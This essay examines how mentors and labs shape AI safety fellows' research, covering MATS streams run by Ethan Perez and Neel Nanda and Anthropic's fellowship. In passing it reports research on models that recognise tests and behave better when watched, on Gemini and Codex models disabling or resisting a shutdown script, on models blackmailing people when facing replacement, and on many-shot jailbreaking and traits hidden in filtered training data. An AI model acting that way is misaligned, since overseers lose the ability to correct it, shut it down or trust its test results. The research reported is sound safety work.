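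Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tried again with language models as the debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. John Hughes and Dan Valentine listed MATS as an affiliation, and MATS funded them for part of the project. Hughes ran the experiments with language models, and Valentine ran the ones with people. Akbir Khan of University College London led the project and had other funding. Perez and Bowman, both at Anthropic by then, advised, and the paper credits Perez with "a tremendous amount of experimental ideas". Anthropic also contributed money.

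The experiment used questions about science-fiction stories roughly 7,000 tokens long, and each question had one right answer and one tempting wrong one. Two copies of a model argued for opposite answers over three rounds in front of a judge. Only the debaters could read the story, but a tool marked which of their quotations came from it. Khan and colleagues compared this with judges who had no help and with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for an answer that may be right or wrong while the judge asks questions.

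| Judge | Accuracy with no help | With a consultant | With a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

They then made the models more persuasive by generating several versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model liked best. Judges of debates became more accurate, while judges listening to a lone consultant became less accurate. To measure persuasiveness, they used the Elo scale from chess, on which a debater with a rating lead of *d* points should win this share of its debates:

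1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A lead of 100 Elo points means winning about 64% of the time. Elo ratings depend only on who wins, so researchers could also calculate them for questions whose answers nobody knows.

Khan and colleagues acknowledged a big caveat to these results. Their debaters were better informed than the judge but not necessarily better at reasoning, and the judge could rely on verified quotations. A debater might do well just by finding the right passage and showing it to the judge, which wouldn't help much if both sides could see all the evidence and the judge still couldn't follow it.

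Later work has mostly supported this. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, found that debate beat consultancy on every task when they assigned the consultant's side at random. But it beat asking the judge directly only when the debaters had information the judge lacked, and results on other tasks were mixed. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, let the judge see everything and tested five pairs of models on coding and logic problems. Adding a critic helped on three pairs. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. One independent critique gave nearly all the benefit, so the back-and-forth added little.

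People may be better judges of debates than weak AI models are. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked non-experts about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy didn't help. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Debate may be more useful for training. Carro and colleagues credit *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) with the first evidence that training through debate reduces reward hacking (earning high scores in ways the trainers didn't intend), compared with ordinary training on an AI judge's ratings. Whether it would also work on tasks that no program can mark automatically is still unknown.

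So the two fellows worked on a question that their mentors had cared about for years, and it was a good one, because researchers at other organisations are still testing it. Their choice of question is weaker evidence that they took on a company's priorities, because Perez published on debate two years before Anthropic existed and brought the interest with him. If we only compared fellows' topics with those of their mentors' employers, we couldn't tell whether the fellows were following a mentor or a lab.

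Hughes and Perez were still working together in January 2025, after the paper. By then, Hughes was an independent researcher, and the two were writing advice for new fellows.

### Research taste in writing

Perez has written down much of the research taste that many mentors teach only in conversation. *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* (Perez, 2024) lists what his strong collaborators tend to do well and gives each item a rough weight. Getting ideas to work quickly counts for 70%, including 45 points for implementation speed. Choosing the project's direction counts for 20%, split evenly between daily decisions and deciding what is worth studying. Clear communication counts for 5%, and everything else makes up the remaining 5%. With beginners, he puts even more weight on execution because he often sets the direction himself.

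MATS, by contrast, based most of the marks for a fellow's research plan on the danger it addressed and how the project would reduce it. The two aren't strictly comparable, since a plan is mostly reasoning and a collaborator has to write code. Still, a fellow who got both kinds of advice would have good reason to spend most of the week following Perez's, because the mentor's opinion matters more for what comes next.

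Much of the advice would be sensible in almost any science. Perez tells fellows to start with the informative test that takes the least effort, to bring their own list of next steps to meetings, and to speak up early when they're stuck. In *How I select alignment research projects*, he explains that he writes a two-page plan and sends it to people who might tell him that the project wouldn't matter even if it succeeded. He also keeps the best alternative in mind, which makes it easier to drop a project that is progressing slowly. He thinks beginners should usually work on one project at a time.

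Perez's other tips suit short experiments on current language models. He wants most experiments to finish within about 16 hours, so that a fellow can start one in the evening and read the results in the morning. He treats a loop of more than a day as a warning sign, and a month of setup before the first result as a worse one. He advises fellows to begin by sending a model 10 to 100 messages and to leave reinforcement learning until last. He thinks reading papers is generally less informative than running experiments, except for new projects and in areas with a lot of relevant earlier work.

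Perez excludes interpretability from this advice, and says that some research on control and model organisms needs more thinking and fewer experiments. Evan Hubinger, for instance, spent a week working out which kind of misbehaving model would be worth building, which partly led to the "sleeper agents" work on hidden behaviour that safety training fails to remove. Perez also gives a counterexample to the rule about setup work. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, now a standard way of training chatbots, may have taken OpenAI staff many months to get going, so a fellow who followed the rule strictly would have turned that project down.

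One reader of the interview objected that Perez's method amounts to starting from whatever is quick and whatever other people are talking about. Such projects will produce papers, the reader argued, but someone else would probably have done them anyway. Perez replied that some existing agendas are promising and too few people are carrying them out well, and that anyone who doubts those agendas should not use his approach. The two disagree about whether the field mainly lacks ideas or people to carry them out. Teaching fellows to work fast on their mentor's agenda is a good use of a summer if the main shortage is of people, but it gives fellows little practice at coming up with ideas, which is a problem if ideas are scarcer.

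Fellows also get shared code, which Hughes and Perez released in *Tips and Code for Empirical Research Workflows* for those working with Perez and other mentors from Anthropic's alignment team. The code handles routine jobs such as querying many models at once and fine-tuning them, and many fellows copy a template from it before they start a project. Hughes and Perez recommend starting in "de-risk mode", with rough code that answers the most important question fast, and tidying up only when an idea looks promising. Perez spends about 75% of his time in this mode. He and his collaborators first tested many-shot jailbreaking, which uses a long run of examples to get around a model's safeguards, in about 50 lines of code.

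Good shared code saves beginners weeks, and anyone can use it, even without a lab mentor. The code probably also affects which projects they choose. If testing a jailbreak takes an afternoon and studying how a team of people relies on an AI system takes two months of building, most fellows will test the jailbreak, even if no mentor discourages the other project. Hughes and Perez also recommend contributing to the code as preparation for a job "somewhere like Anthropic", which gives fellows another reason to learn the company's way of working.

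The advice has spread beyond MATS. MAIA, a student AI alignment group at MIT, recommends a 2024 piece by Perez called *Bottom-Up Alignment Research* in its course and teaches students to design "fast experimental loops". The reading list also includes Paul Christiano on his research methodology, so students encounter a more theoretical approach that a fellow who spends twelve weeks with one mentor may not see.

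In his tips, Perez says the main way to learn from a mentor is to build a strong mental model of what the mentor would say. This is close to the first half of MATS's rule, "download but don't defer", and the second half, not deferring, is up to the fellow. Perez says some people who worked with him came to disagree with how he does research and left for directions that interested them more. He thinks working with someone who has strong opinions is a good way to form your own.

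### How much choice the menu gives

A pitch session offers more choice than most supervisors can. One mentor might have three or four projects, while dozens of researchers could easily bring thirty or forty. Some mentors outside the labs also offer a narrower range than a pitch session. The Alignment Research Center, for example, chooses projects with its fellows to fit its own research goals, and all of its work belongs to one programme. The megastream is probably an improvement for someone who would otherwise have had a single lab supervisor.

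It's less clear for someone who would have worked independently. The variety of pitches matters more than their number. Forty ways to monitor a coding agent would give a fellow less real choice than five projects from people who disagree about what is dangerous. Anthropic runs the session, so it presumably has a say in who pitches. The pitches could resemble each other even if Anthropic excluded no one, because people usually invite colleagues whose work they know and like.

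People from outside Anthropic also pitch projects, which is the best reason to think the options reflect more than Anthropic's needs. MATS gives Redwood's Buck Shlegeris as an example of someone who could become a primary mentor. A fellow could therefore join a stream named after two labs and spend the summer working for a non-profit, and anyone counting lab mentorship by stream would misclassify that fellow. But Redwood has close ties to Anthropic. Roger worked at Redwood before he joined Anthropic, and Perez sends Redwood his project plans because he values the criticism. Redwood's researchers can question an Anthropic project without having to please a manager, though they are likely to share many of Anthropic's views about which problems are interesting.

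MATS's page for the Anthropic stream, which seems to be the newer of the two, describes the same session but no longer mentions pitches from Redwood, OpenAI or anyone else outside the company. MATS may just have shortened the text. If outsiders have stopped pitching, fellows have lost the project options that Anthropic's priorities shaped least. Anthropic could clear this up by publishing each summer's pitches, along with the pitchers' employers and the number of fellows who wanted each project.

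## Neel Nanda's interpretability stream

Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, asks applicants to do a small piece of interpretability research to be considered, then a larger one to win a place. Megastream fellows, by contrast, get a place before they have a project. Nanda has mentored since the winter 2022–23 cohort, and MATS put his total at about 60 fellows in its listing for summer 2026. That is about 13% of all MATS fellows up to then, so a change in what he finds interesting could affect a lot of people.

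Nanda can supervise eight fellows partly because they work in pairs. He schedules an hour and a half of meetings a week with each pair, or six hours in total. In an interview with The Inside View, *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, he discusses how mentoring nine people at once helped his own research.

### A research problem as the entrance exam

For the winter of 2023–24, Nanda asked applicants to spend about ten hours, and at most 16, on a small open problem in mechanistic interpretability and show their progress. By August 2025 he was asking for about 12 hours, with a limit of 20 plus up to two more for a summary, according to *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open Due Aug 29*. Applicants choose the problem themselves, though he offers a long list of suggestions. He wants them to form a hypothesis, look for evidence for and against it, and write it up clearly, ideally teaching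 him something new.

About 32 people then join a paid five-week online programme, which Nanda used to call the training phase and now calls the exploration phase. The first three weeks are part-time preparation. In 2023–24, trainees watched Nanda do research live, read papers together, and debated whether mechanistic interpretability was useful. The last two weeks are a full-time research sprint in pairs. Nanda then picks about eight fellows, mainly based on how well they do in the sprint. In 2023–24 he took 10 of 30 trainees, and the successful pairs continued their sprint projects. *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (Ha, 2025) lists the exploration phase for February and the final selection for mid-March, before the in-person programme starts in June.

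A fellow in this stream can therefore arrive with a project that two newcomers chose and already tested. That is more independence than most fellows have at the start, although the pair will have spent three weeks with Nanda before choosing the project.

The application also selects for interest in interpretability. A good programmer who finds the subject dull is unlikely to give up a weekend to it, and Nanda tells people that if the task doesn't sound fun, they probably shouldn't apply. Someone who already follows the subject will also find it easier to tell a promising question from one that other people have answered. Nanda accepts any application that shows strong research skill, but says he will be "more excited about those matching my research interests". The standard tests that MATS now gives empirical applicants before they choose a stream should select for interest much less, because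 a person can have good research taste without caring about any particular mentor's subject.

However, five of Nanda's eight fellows in the summer of 2025 had done very little interpretability before. A mentor who selected fellows by their publications would probably have missed them, so the task does open the field to outsiders, provided they are interested in interpretability.

Some of that liking may come from the application itself. Nanda gives applicants a file of about 600,000 tokens, drawn from key papers, tutorials, code and his own posts, to load into a language model while they work. He says that some unsuccessful applicants enjoyed the task so much that they decided on a research career. MATS quotes Jay Bailey, who didn't get a place but said the training helped settle whether to pursue interpretability long term, and Itamar Pres, who came out of it "eager to do more work". MATS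 chose these testimonials, so we can't infer from them how common the experience is. But they do show that a survey meant to separate selection from transmission would have to reach people before they opened these materials, because the first day of the fellowship would be too late.

Once fellows start, Nanda considers it his main role to "lend you my research taste and bootstrap your own". He helps them choose a problem, abandon dead ends and think of other explanations for a result. He compares learning taste to training a neural network on too little data, because it can take months to find out whether a project was a good idea. A mentor's corrections provide examples much faster. Like Perez, he wants people to learn to predict what their mentor will say. He tells them to work out why their wrong predictions were wrong, and fellows who get good at predicting him also learn to reproduce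 his preferences.

### From reverse-engineering to "pragmatic" interpretability

Those preferences have changed a lot. Nanda told the podcast AXRP (2023) that the core goal of the field was to take a finished network and be "really good at understanding what it does and why". His team then spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is an extra network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of a few components out of many thousands. Researchers hope that each component stands for a concept a person can name. In a progress update from that period, Google DeepMind said the team's two main goals were to make SAEs work on larger models and to do more basic science on them.

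By August 2025, Nanda was telling applicants that he had become fairly pessimistic about completely reverse-engineering models. He was now keener on "model biology", which studies a model's high-level behaviour, and on using interpretability for practical tasks. That December, his team at Google DeepMind explained the change at length in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

One reason was disappointment with SAEs. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the post, Nanda says he learned little in the first half of 2024, when the team was improving its scores for how accurately SAEs reproduce a model's activity. Nobody knew how much a slightly better score mattered. The team learned more once it asked what SAEs could do. SAEs were good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but simpler methods worked better when researchers already knew which concept they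 wanted to detect or change. One of these methods is the probe, a simple classifier that learns to detect one thing, such as a harmful request, from the model's internal activity. Nanda told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that he had become "a big convert to probes".

The other reason was that the models had changed. By 2025 they sometimes recognised that they were being tested or appeared to scheme, so researchers could study behaviour that had been mostly hypothetical. Many older interpretability methods also worked poorly on large models that reason at length and use tools.

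A researcher taking the pragmatic approach first asks what would have to happen for things to go well with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most intellectual work. The researcher then picks a problem this raises that interpretability researchers are unusually well placed to solve and can study in today's models. Next, the researcher finds a "proxy task", something measurable now that should indicate progress towards the long-term aim, or "North Star", and tries the simplest methods first.

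The team's main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the model's rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%, apparently because it could tell that it was in a test. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic measured how the model's internal activity differed between a prompt about being tested and one like an ordinary user's, then subtracted that difference while the model ran. The rate rose to about 8%. Nanda's team says the subtraction itself might have caused some of the bad behaviour, but thinks this unlikely. The method needed one pair of prompts, and SAEs did no better despite years of work on them.

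Some questions can be answered with even simpler methods. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also describes an experiment in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished some maths problems. The team read the model's written reasoning, guessed that it was confused by conflicting instructions, and added an instruction that shutdown took priority. Gemini then always complied. The finding was convenient for Google, but people elsewhere can try the key test because it only requires a change of wording. The research group Palisade tried it and found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted shutdown.

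Nanda's team still allows for curiosity, within limits. It aims to know within two weeks whether a direction is working. It often recommends that early-stage researchers set a tentative proxy task from the start, because open-ended exploration needs more research taste. This advice seems sensible for someone with 12 weeks, but like Perez's, it gives fellows less practice at open-ended work.

Google may have influenced this approach, since a company has obvious uses for better ways to test and monitor its models and fewer for a complete account of how one works. The team anticipated this concern, saying that it has "a lot of autonomy" and that people outside AI companies, including Buck Shlegeris and Stephen Casper, had argued for a similar approach. The team's autonomy is hard for outsiders to check. The support from outside critics is better evidence against Google's influence, because they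 had no need to please the company.

The employer probably has more effect on which problems the team picks. The team looks for projects that it can do better than outsiders because of its access to frontier models, training data and computing. Fellows may not have the same access, but the preference for simple methods helps them because such methods usually need less computing.

### Did fellows change their mentor's mind?

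Two of Nanda's fellows produced part of the evidence against SAEs. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, February 2025) found that SAEs gave no consistent advantage on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as telling from a headline whether the story had run on the front page. Most comparisons tested whether a researcher who could already choose among ordinary probes would do better with SAE-based ones as an extra option. SAEs also gave no consistent advantage when the team made the tasks harder in four ways, for example by providing very little data or mislabelling some of it.

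Subhash Kantamneni and Joshua Engels, both at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, co-led the project as part of Nanda's MATS stream. Nanda was the main senior author, and Senthooran Rajamanoharan from his Google DeepMind team also advised.

Soon afterwards, the team published its own post on giving SAEs lower priority. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues had tried to use SAEs to detect harmful requests, including ones disguised in ways the detector hadn't seen in training, but ordinary probes did better. They called this result alone "disheartening but not enough to pivot", but also cited negative results from three parallel projects, including the fellows' paper. The team put basic research on SAEs aside, at least for a while, and turned to questions such as how to interpret models that reason before answering.

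By the team's own account, the fellows' work contributed to a change in a frontier developer's research priorities. It's hard to say how much, but the paper probably wasn't decisive. The team was already testing SAEs on practical tasks, and said that no single negative result was a strong reason to change course. Without the fellows' paper, it would still have had its own experiment and two others, one of which had a team member, Arthur Conmy, as a co-author.

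Nanda also influenced the paper. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels, the two fellows, admit that they "really wanted SAEs to win". At one point they believed that only SAEs could reveal certain flaws in a dataset, such as AI-written passages ending in a full stop more often than human ones. Nanda suggested running a similar check with an ordinary probe, and to their surprise it worked too. The fellows say they learned the importance of strong baselines, meaning simple methods that a new one has to beat. Nanda passed on his research taste to them, but in this case it helped them find evidence against a technique his team had spent a year on.

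Fellows can also influence a mentor much later, as colleagues. Conmy, a former fellow of Nanda's, now leads Google DeepMind's Applied Interpretability team under him. Conmy co-wrote the post about SAEs, and the December post credits him with its definition of mechanistic interpretability. He was an employee by then, so his influence reflects whom the lab had hired more than what outsiders can achieve in 12 weeks.

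### When the mentor changes direction

Projects from before and after the change look different. In January 2025, Caples, Nainani and colleagues reported in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* on work they had begun in Nanda's sprint. They tried to trace how SAE components work together inside a model with nine billion parameters, which fits the older goal of reverse-engineering. Nanda's suggested topics for summer 2026 included detecting deception, working out why a model did something worrying, and stopping models from noticing tests, but not SAEs.

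This comparison is seriously limited because it sets one project against a list of suggestions, which fellows may not have followed. The *Pragmatic Vision* post cites a study of evaluation awareness in open-source models by Hua and colleagues, which would fit the new list well, but it doesn't specify whether any of them were fellows. Kantamneni and Engels also published their critical paper only a month after Caples and Nainani's report, before the official change of direction, so researchers in the stream already disagreed.

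Even a full list of projects would not show why fellows' research topics changed. Nanda told applicants about his new interests in August 2025 and said he preferred applications that matched them, so later fellows may have held those interests before they met him. Meanwhile, better models gave everyone in the field new things to study. Following individual researchers over time is more informative. Engels had published research on SAEs before the critical paper, so his emphasis changed while he was working with Nanda, though the results alone might have persuaded him. Joseph Bloom, a fellow in the winter of 2023–24, had written software for SAEs. According to MATS, he now heads model transparency at the UK AI Security Institute, where his team has studied how to detect models that deliberately underperform in tests.

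Bloom's career is one sign that people can move on when a technique goes out of favour. Nanda's team argues that interpretability researchers in general can do the same, because knowing how to test a hypothesis about a model remains useful when the tools change. The change is probably hardest on people who have spent months preparing with older material and then find that the mentor wants something else. Nanda reduces this problem by describing his current interests in the call for applications. The team also said it still saw value in SAE research, particularly on the technique's limitations, so fellows in the middle of such a project had no reason to drop it.

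The bigger risk for the field is that many researchers will repeat one mentor's mistakes. Having 60 fellows learn from the same mentor works against MATS's original aim of backing varied research. A commenter on the December post who had long doubted mechanistic interpretability blamed a "genius worship culture" for its years of dominance. This concentration also spreads corrections faster, which is good only if the new direction is better.

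*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that if interpretability always has to beat methods that take fewer resources on a measurable task, only work that scores well will survive, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model better. A commenter on the December post worried that newcomers would abandon the search for a deep theory of intelligence "before they even know what they've given up on". Others replied that most progress comes from small improvements, which could reduce the risk substantially.

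The worry about newcomers seems stronger than the case against the approach itself. Nanda spent years on the more ambitious version of interpretability and can explain why he left it. A fellow who starts in 2026 learns his conclusion without having that experience, and may have won a place partly by agreeing with it. MATS offers an alternative in the Alignment Research Center's stream, which still pursues the more ambitious goal, but a fellow who has already spent five weeks with Nanda is less likely to look for it.

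### One sprint, several mentors

Nanda's selection process also supplies fellows to other mentors. He turns down about three-quarters of the people who reach the exploration phase. In the summer of 2025, five of those he turned down found another MATS mentor as a result of taking part, and he helped eight to ten write papers based on their sprint projects. Counting his own eight fellows, at least 13 people in that cohort had come through his programme.

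Conmy, who has his own stream, tells applicants that he will interview people from Nanda's sprint whom Nanda doesn't take on. His stream compares interpretability techniques with simpler methods, so it has much in common with the pragmatic approach. Candidates benefit from a second chance with someone who may value different strengths, but both mentors work at Google DeepMind, and one used to supervise the other. Anyone counting fellows by mentor would credit some of these people to Conmy alone, even though they passed Nanda's test and spent five weeks in his programme.

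The sprint could also help to measure a mentor's influence. Pairs who narrowly win a place and pairs who narrowly miss one have done the same task and had the same training, so they probably have similar interests. If the first group later stayed much closer to Nanda's agenda than the second, selection would be a poor explanation for the difference. Only a few people in each cohort would fall near the line, and those who went on to work with Conmy would have to be analysed separately. But Nanda has now run the process often enough to make the comparison worth trying.

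## The fellowships run by Anthropic and OpenAI

Nanda's fellows belong to MATS, which pays them and lets them change mentors. Anthropic and OpenAI run their own fellowships, in which the company pays the fellows, supplies most of the mentors and chooses which topics to offer. If company priorities spread through mentoring, the effect should be strongest in these programmes.

### From a small pilot to five workstreams

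Anthropic planned its pilot fellowship for 10 to 15 fellows, who would work with its researchers for six months from March 2025. Over the previous year, it had finished about a dozen projects with outside collaborators, including the debate study by Khan and colleagues. It wanted every fellow to be first or joint first author of a paper. Anthropic had found that helping newcomers sped up work on its own safety priorities, and also thought that safe AI needed "a diversity of perspectives". SERI had similar aims for MATS in 2022 and tried to reconcile them by choosing a mix of mentors. A company is less able to do this because its mentors have all chosen to work in the same place.

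In August 2025, Anthropic offered fellowships of about two months, with four more possible "based on how well the collaboration is going". These fellows had a strong reason not to argue with their mentors about research direction in the first few weeks. The 2026 cohorts got four months from the start, with a possible extension, which reduces that pressure.

Anthropic's fellowship had taken more than 200 fellows in less than two years when it invited applications for January 2027. MATS took four years to reach 446.

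For 2026, Anthropic offered fellows in the United States a stipend of $3,850 a week, a computing budget of about $15,000 a month, and a desk in a shared workspace. The stipend comes to roughly $16,700 a month, more than two and a half times what MATS offers for winter 2027, although MATS also covers housing and meals. Over four months, a fellow costs Anthropic up to about $127,000 in stipend and computing. If 35% of fellows take a job at Anthropic, which is close to the rate it reports, the company spends about $360,000 per hire. It could probably justify this spending as recruitment alone, whatever the fellows' papers were about.

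In June 2026, Anthropic expanded the programme beyond safety. It now had five workstreams: safety, security, machine-learning systems, reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results), and economics and policy. Nine of the 31 potential mentors were in the systems and reinforcement-learning workstreams. One possible project there was to build practice tasks that would make Claude, Anthropic's model, better in the fellow's area of expertise.

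Anthropic describes some of the fellowship work as "capabilities-focused" and supports the fellows who do it directly. Safety and security fellows get support from Constellation, a Berkeley non-profit that also handles applications. Applicants could state which workstreams they preferred, but by default Anthropic considered them for all five. It said it was working on separate applications for future rounds. Until those are in place, someone who applies to work on AI safety could be offered a fellowship on making Claude more capable. Anyone who counts former Anthropic fellows as new safety researchers now has to check which workstream they joined.

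### Who chooses the questions

Anthropic requires fellows to do an empirical project "aligned with our research priorities". As in the megastream, fellows choose from mentors' pitches, then shape the project with the mentor. Anthropic probably rarely has to enforce this rule, since mentors mostly pitch extensions of their own work, which already fits the company's priorities.

Those priorities are fairly broad. The safety workstream covers scalable oversight, robustness and control, model organisms, interpretability and AI welfare. But a fellow would struggle to describe proving theorems about goal-directed systems as empirical work, or to find a mentor for a history of broken safety promises. The economics and policy workstream similarly looks for people who can take direction "rather than needing to pursue a predetermined research agenda". Its suggested projects include AI's effects on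 jobs and early warning signs that AI is speeding up its own development, but none is about how governments should regulate companies like Anthropic.

Eight of the 12 potential safety mentors in the June call also appear in MATS's megastream, so applying to both programmes gives a newcomer two chances of getting in but few additional supervisors to choose from.

Anthropic also says that good candidates would be "interested in a full-time role at Anthropic". This isn't a strict requirement, and the company encourages people to apply even if they don't meet every criterion. Still, it makes anyone who objects to working at a frontier developer a weaker fit. Some of them won't apply, so mentors will meet fewer fellows who disagree with the company's strategy of building powerful AI in order to make it safe, even if the mentors don't change anyone's views.

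Within these limits, fellows have done some work that benefits Anthropic and some that benefits outside researchers. One fellow developed a way to block whole classes of jailbreaks from only a handful of examples. Anthropic calls this a key component of its ASL-3 safeguards, the stricter protections it applies to models that could help people do serious harm. Other fellows wrote open-source software for tracing the internal steps a model takes to reach an answer, which lets outsiders do a kind of interpretability research that began inside the company.

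A third project is harder to classify. Fellows put 16 models from several companies into simulated office jobs where they could send emails and read sensitive files. When the models faced replacement or a conflict with their goals, some resorted to blackmail. The finding supports Anthropic's argument that advanced AI is dangerous, which may help explain why the company wanted the study. It also gives evidence to people who think Anthropic should stop building such models.

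### Papers and jobs

Anthropic's calls for applications give different figures for how fellows have done.

| Call for applications | Papers | Jobs at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Cohorts starting in May and July 2026 | Over 80% of fellows in previous cohorts produced papers | Over 40% received a full-time offer |
| June 2026 call | Over 80% in one earlier cohort produced papers | 25–50% received a full-time offer |
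| Cohort starting in January 2027 | Over 65% of fellows have published work | Over 35% joined |

The 80% figure probably comes from an early, small cohort, since the June call attributes it to only one cohort. Producing a paper is not quite the same as publishing one, and recent fellows have had less time to publish, so the later 65% doesn't necessarily mean that fellows have become less productive. Both figures are high for people who may have arrived with no research experience.

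The job figures suggest that most fellows who get an offer accept it. If no more than half received offers and over 35% joined, at least seven in ten offers led to a job, though this is a rough estimate because the figures come from different dates. A high acceptance rate is what we would expect from a programme that looks for people who want to work at the company. A fellow who joins Anthropic may have changed their mind about labs because of a mentor, or may have applied to the fellowship to get the job.

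Anthropic could learn more about the fellowship's effect by tracking the applicants it nearly accepted. If they joined other labs at about the same rate as fellows joined Anthropic, the fellowship would mainly be affecting which company hired them. If most of them left AI safety, the fellowship would be bringing people into the field.

### How a model can learn to like owls from numbers

Anthropic cites *Subliminal Learning* (2025) in several of its calls for applications. The paper, by the fellows Alex Cloud and Minh Le and their co-authors, examines whether one language model can acquire a trait from another through data unrelated to the trait.

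The researchers started with a "teacher" model instructed to have a particular preference, such as a love of owls. They had it continue lists of numbers and discarded any output that contained anything else. They then trained a "student" model on the remaining numbers. The student had never seen the instruction about owls, but it became more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal.

According to Anthropic's summary, harmful tendencies could spread in the same way, even when the data was strictly filtered. The effect appeared only when teacher and student had the same base model (the network before the extra training), which suggests a cause. Two copies of a network respond to training in similar ways, so a change that makes the student better at predicting the teacher's numbers can also move it towards the teacher's other tendencies.

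Researchers elsewhere could test the effect too. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment at the University of Chicago, mostly on two open-weight models, Qwen and Gemma. They generated 10,000 sets of numbers for each trait and asked each student model 50 questions, 100 times each. They also varied the system prompt, the instruction a model reads before a conversation. For Qwen, one version identified the model as Qwen, another identified it as ChatGPT, and a third was empty.

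The table shows how often a student mentioned wolves after training on numbers from a teacher that had been told to love wolves. The rate was 8.9% before training.

| System prompt in training | Tested as Qwen | Tested with no prompt | Tested as ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.8% | 12.9% | 18.8% |
| None | 1.6% | 19.9% | 18.0% |
| ChatGPT | 0.9% | 13.0% | 97.9% |

A student model trained under the name ChatGPT mentioned wolves almost every time when tested under that name, and almost never when called Qwen. A developer who tested it only as Qwen would have missed its preference for wolves.

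The result also depended on the training method. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a cheap way to adjust a model without changing all of its original weights. For each large table of weights *W*₀ that it adjusts, it learns two thin tables, *B* and *A*, and adds their product:

*W* = *W*₀ + (α/*r*)*BA*

Here α sets the size of the change, and the rank *r* is the width of the thin tables. If *W*₀ has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it contains 16 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 trains only 64,000. With a low rank, the model can fit the new data only through a very simple change.

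With the Qwen prompt in both training and testing, 1.0% of answers mentioned wolves at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights instead of using LoRA. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile by-product of particular LoRA settings.

The Chicago team's study is a good reason to doubt that the effect is a general property of language models, but it doesn't explain every result in the original paper. Cloud and colleagues got their most reliable results with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, which they trained through OpenAI's public service. OpenAI does not disclose how that service trains models, so outsiders can't check whether LoRA was responsible there too. The Chicago team also mostly studied harmless preferences for things like animals, trees and bands, while the main safety concern is that misaligned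 behaviour could spread in this way.

### Did the topic serve Anthropic or the field?

Anthropic had an interest in the question because AI companies often train new models on text from older ones. If an older Claude had a hidden flaw and a newer one shared its base model, filtering the text might not keep the flaw out. This risk is greater for a company with many related models than for a researcher who trains a single model from scratch.

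The question is useful to other people too, because anyone can download Qwen, generate data with it and train another copy on the result, and many developers do something similar. Nief and colleagues also warn that an attacker could hide a behaviour in a dataset that looks innocent. Besides the Chicago study, they cite two others that investigated the mechanism, one of which traced the effect to the points where teacher and student would have predicted different numbers. Other groups could continue the research the fellows had started, and even overturn part of it, without Anthropic's help.

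The mentors Anthropic names are Samuel Marks, one of its own researchers, and Owain Evans, who runs the non-profit Truthful AI. Evans had already worked on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in general. Subliminal learning is a natural next question after that work, so the idea may not have come from Anthropic. The company's priorities still mattered, because it was paying for the project and could have favoured a different one.

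I expect someone would have done a project like this eventually, since it needs little equipment and follows from published work. The fellowship probably made it happen sooner and gave it a wider audience. That helps the field, though less than raising a question that nobody outside a lab could have asked.

### Which models fellows can use

Fellows mostly work with open-weight models and public application programming interfaces (APIs), which let a program send requests to a company's model over the internet. One reason is that fellows in the pilot were not Anthropic employees, and the company has secrets to protect. Projects that use public tools are also probably easier to publish, because they contain less that the company would want to remove.

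This makes the research easier to reproduce. The Chicago team could use the same kind of Qwen model as the fellows, change one setting at a time and find out when the effect disappeared. If the fellows had used only an unreleased version of Claude, outsiders would have had to take the result on trust.

Fellows who use only public tools can't study many of the questions that matter most inside a company. A fellow can't easily find out whether subliminal learning still happens under Anthropic's actual training methods for Claude, because that would require access to those methods and to several versions of the model. A fellow also can't compare what a model did in safety tests with what it later did inside the company. Public APIs can change or disappear, which makes old results hard to repeat. Open-weight models avoid that problem, but they may lack the abilities that make the newest systems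 worrying.

The special access that fellows get comes mostly from talking to their mentors. A university group with $15,000 a month could buy much the same computing and API use, but it would find it much harder to get an hour with someone who knows which problems keep coming up in Claude's training. However, a mentor may not be free to explain all the evidence that a problem matters. The fellow then has to take some of it on trust, which makes it hard to learn the mentor's judgement without also deferring to it.

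Anthropic offers better access in other programmes, including two aimed at more established people.

| | Anthropic Fellows | Conceptual Reasoning Fellowship | Anthropic Residency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who it is for | Technical people, with or without research experience | Experts in philosophy, cognitive science, economics, policy and law | Professors, technical founders and senior engineers |
| Length | Four months | Four months | Six weeks to six months |
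| Pay as a yearly rate | About $200,000 | $300,000–$500,000 | $350,000–$500,000 |
| Models | Mostly open-weight models and public APIs | Frontier Claude models and internal evaluation tools | Frontier models |
| Projects | Chosen from mentors' pitches | Matched to the fellow's background | Outlined by Anthropic researchers and matched to the resident's interests |

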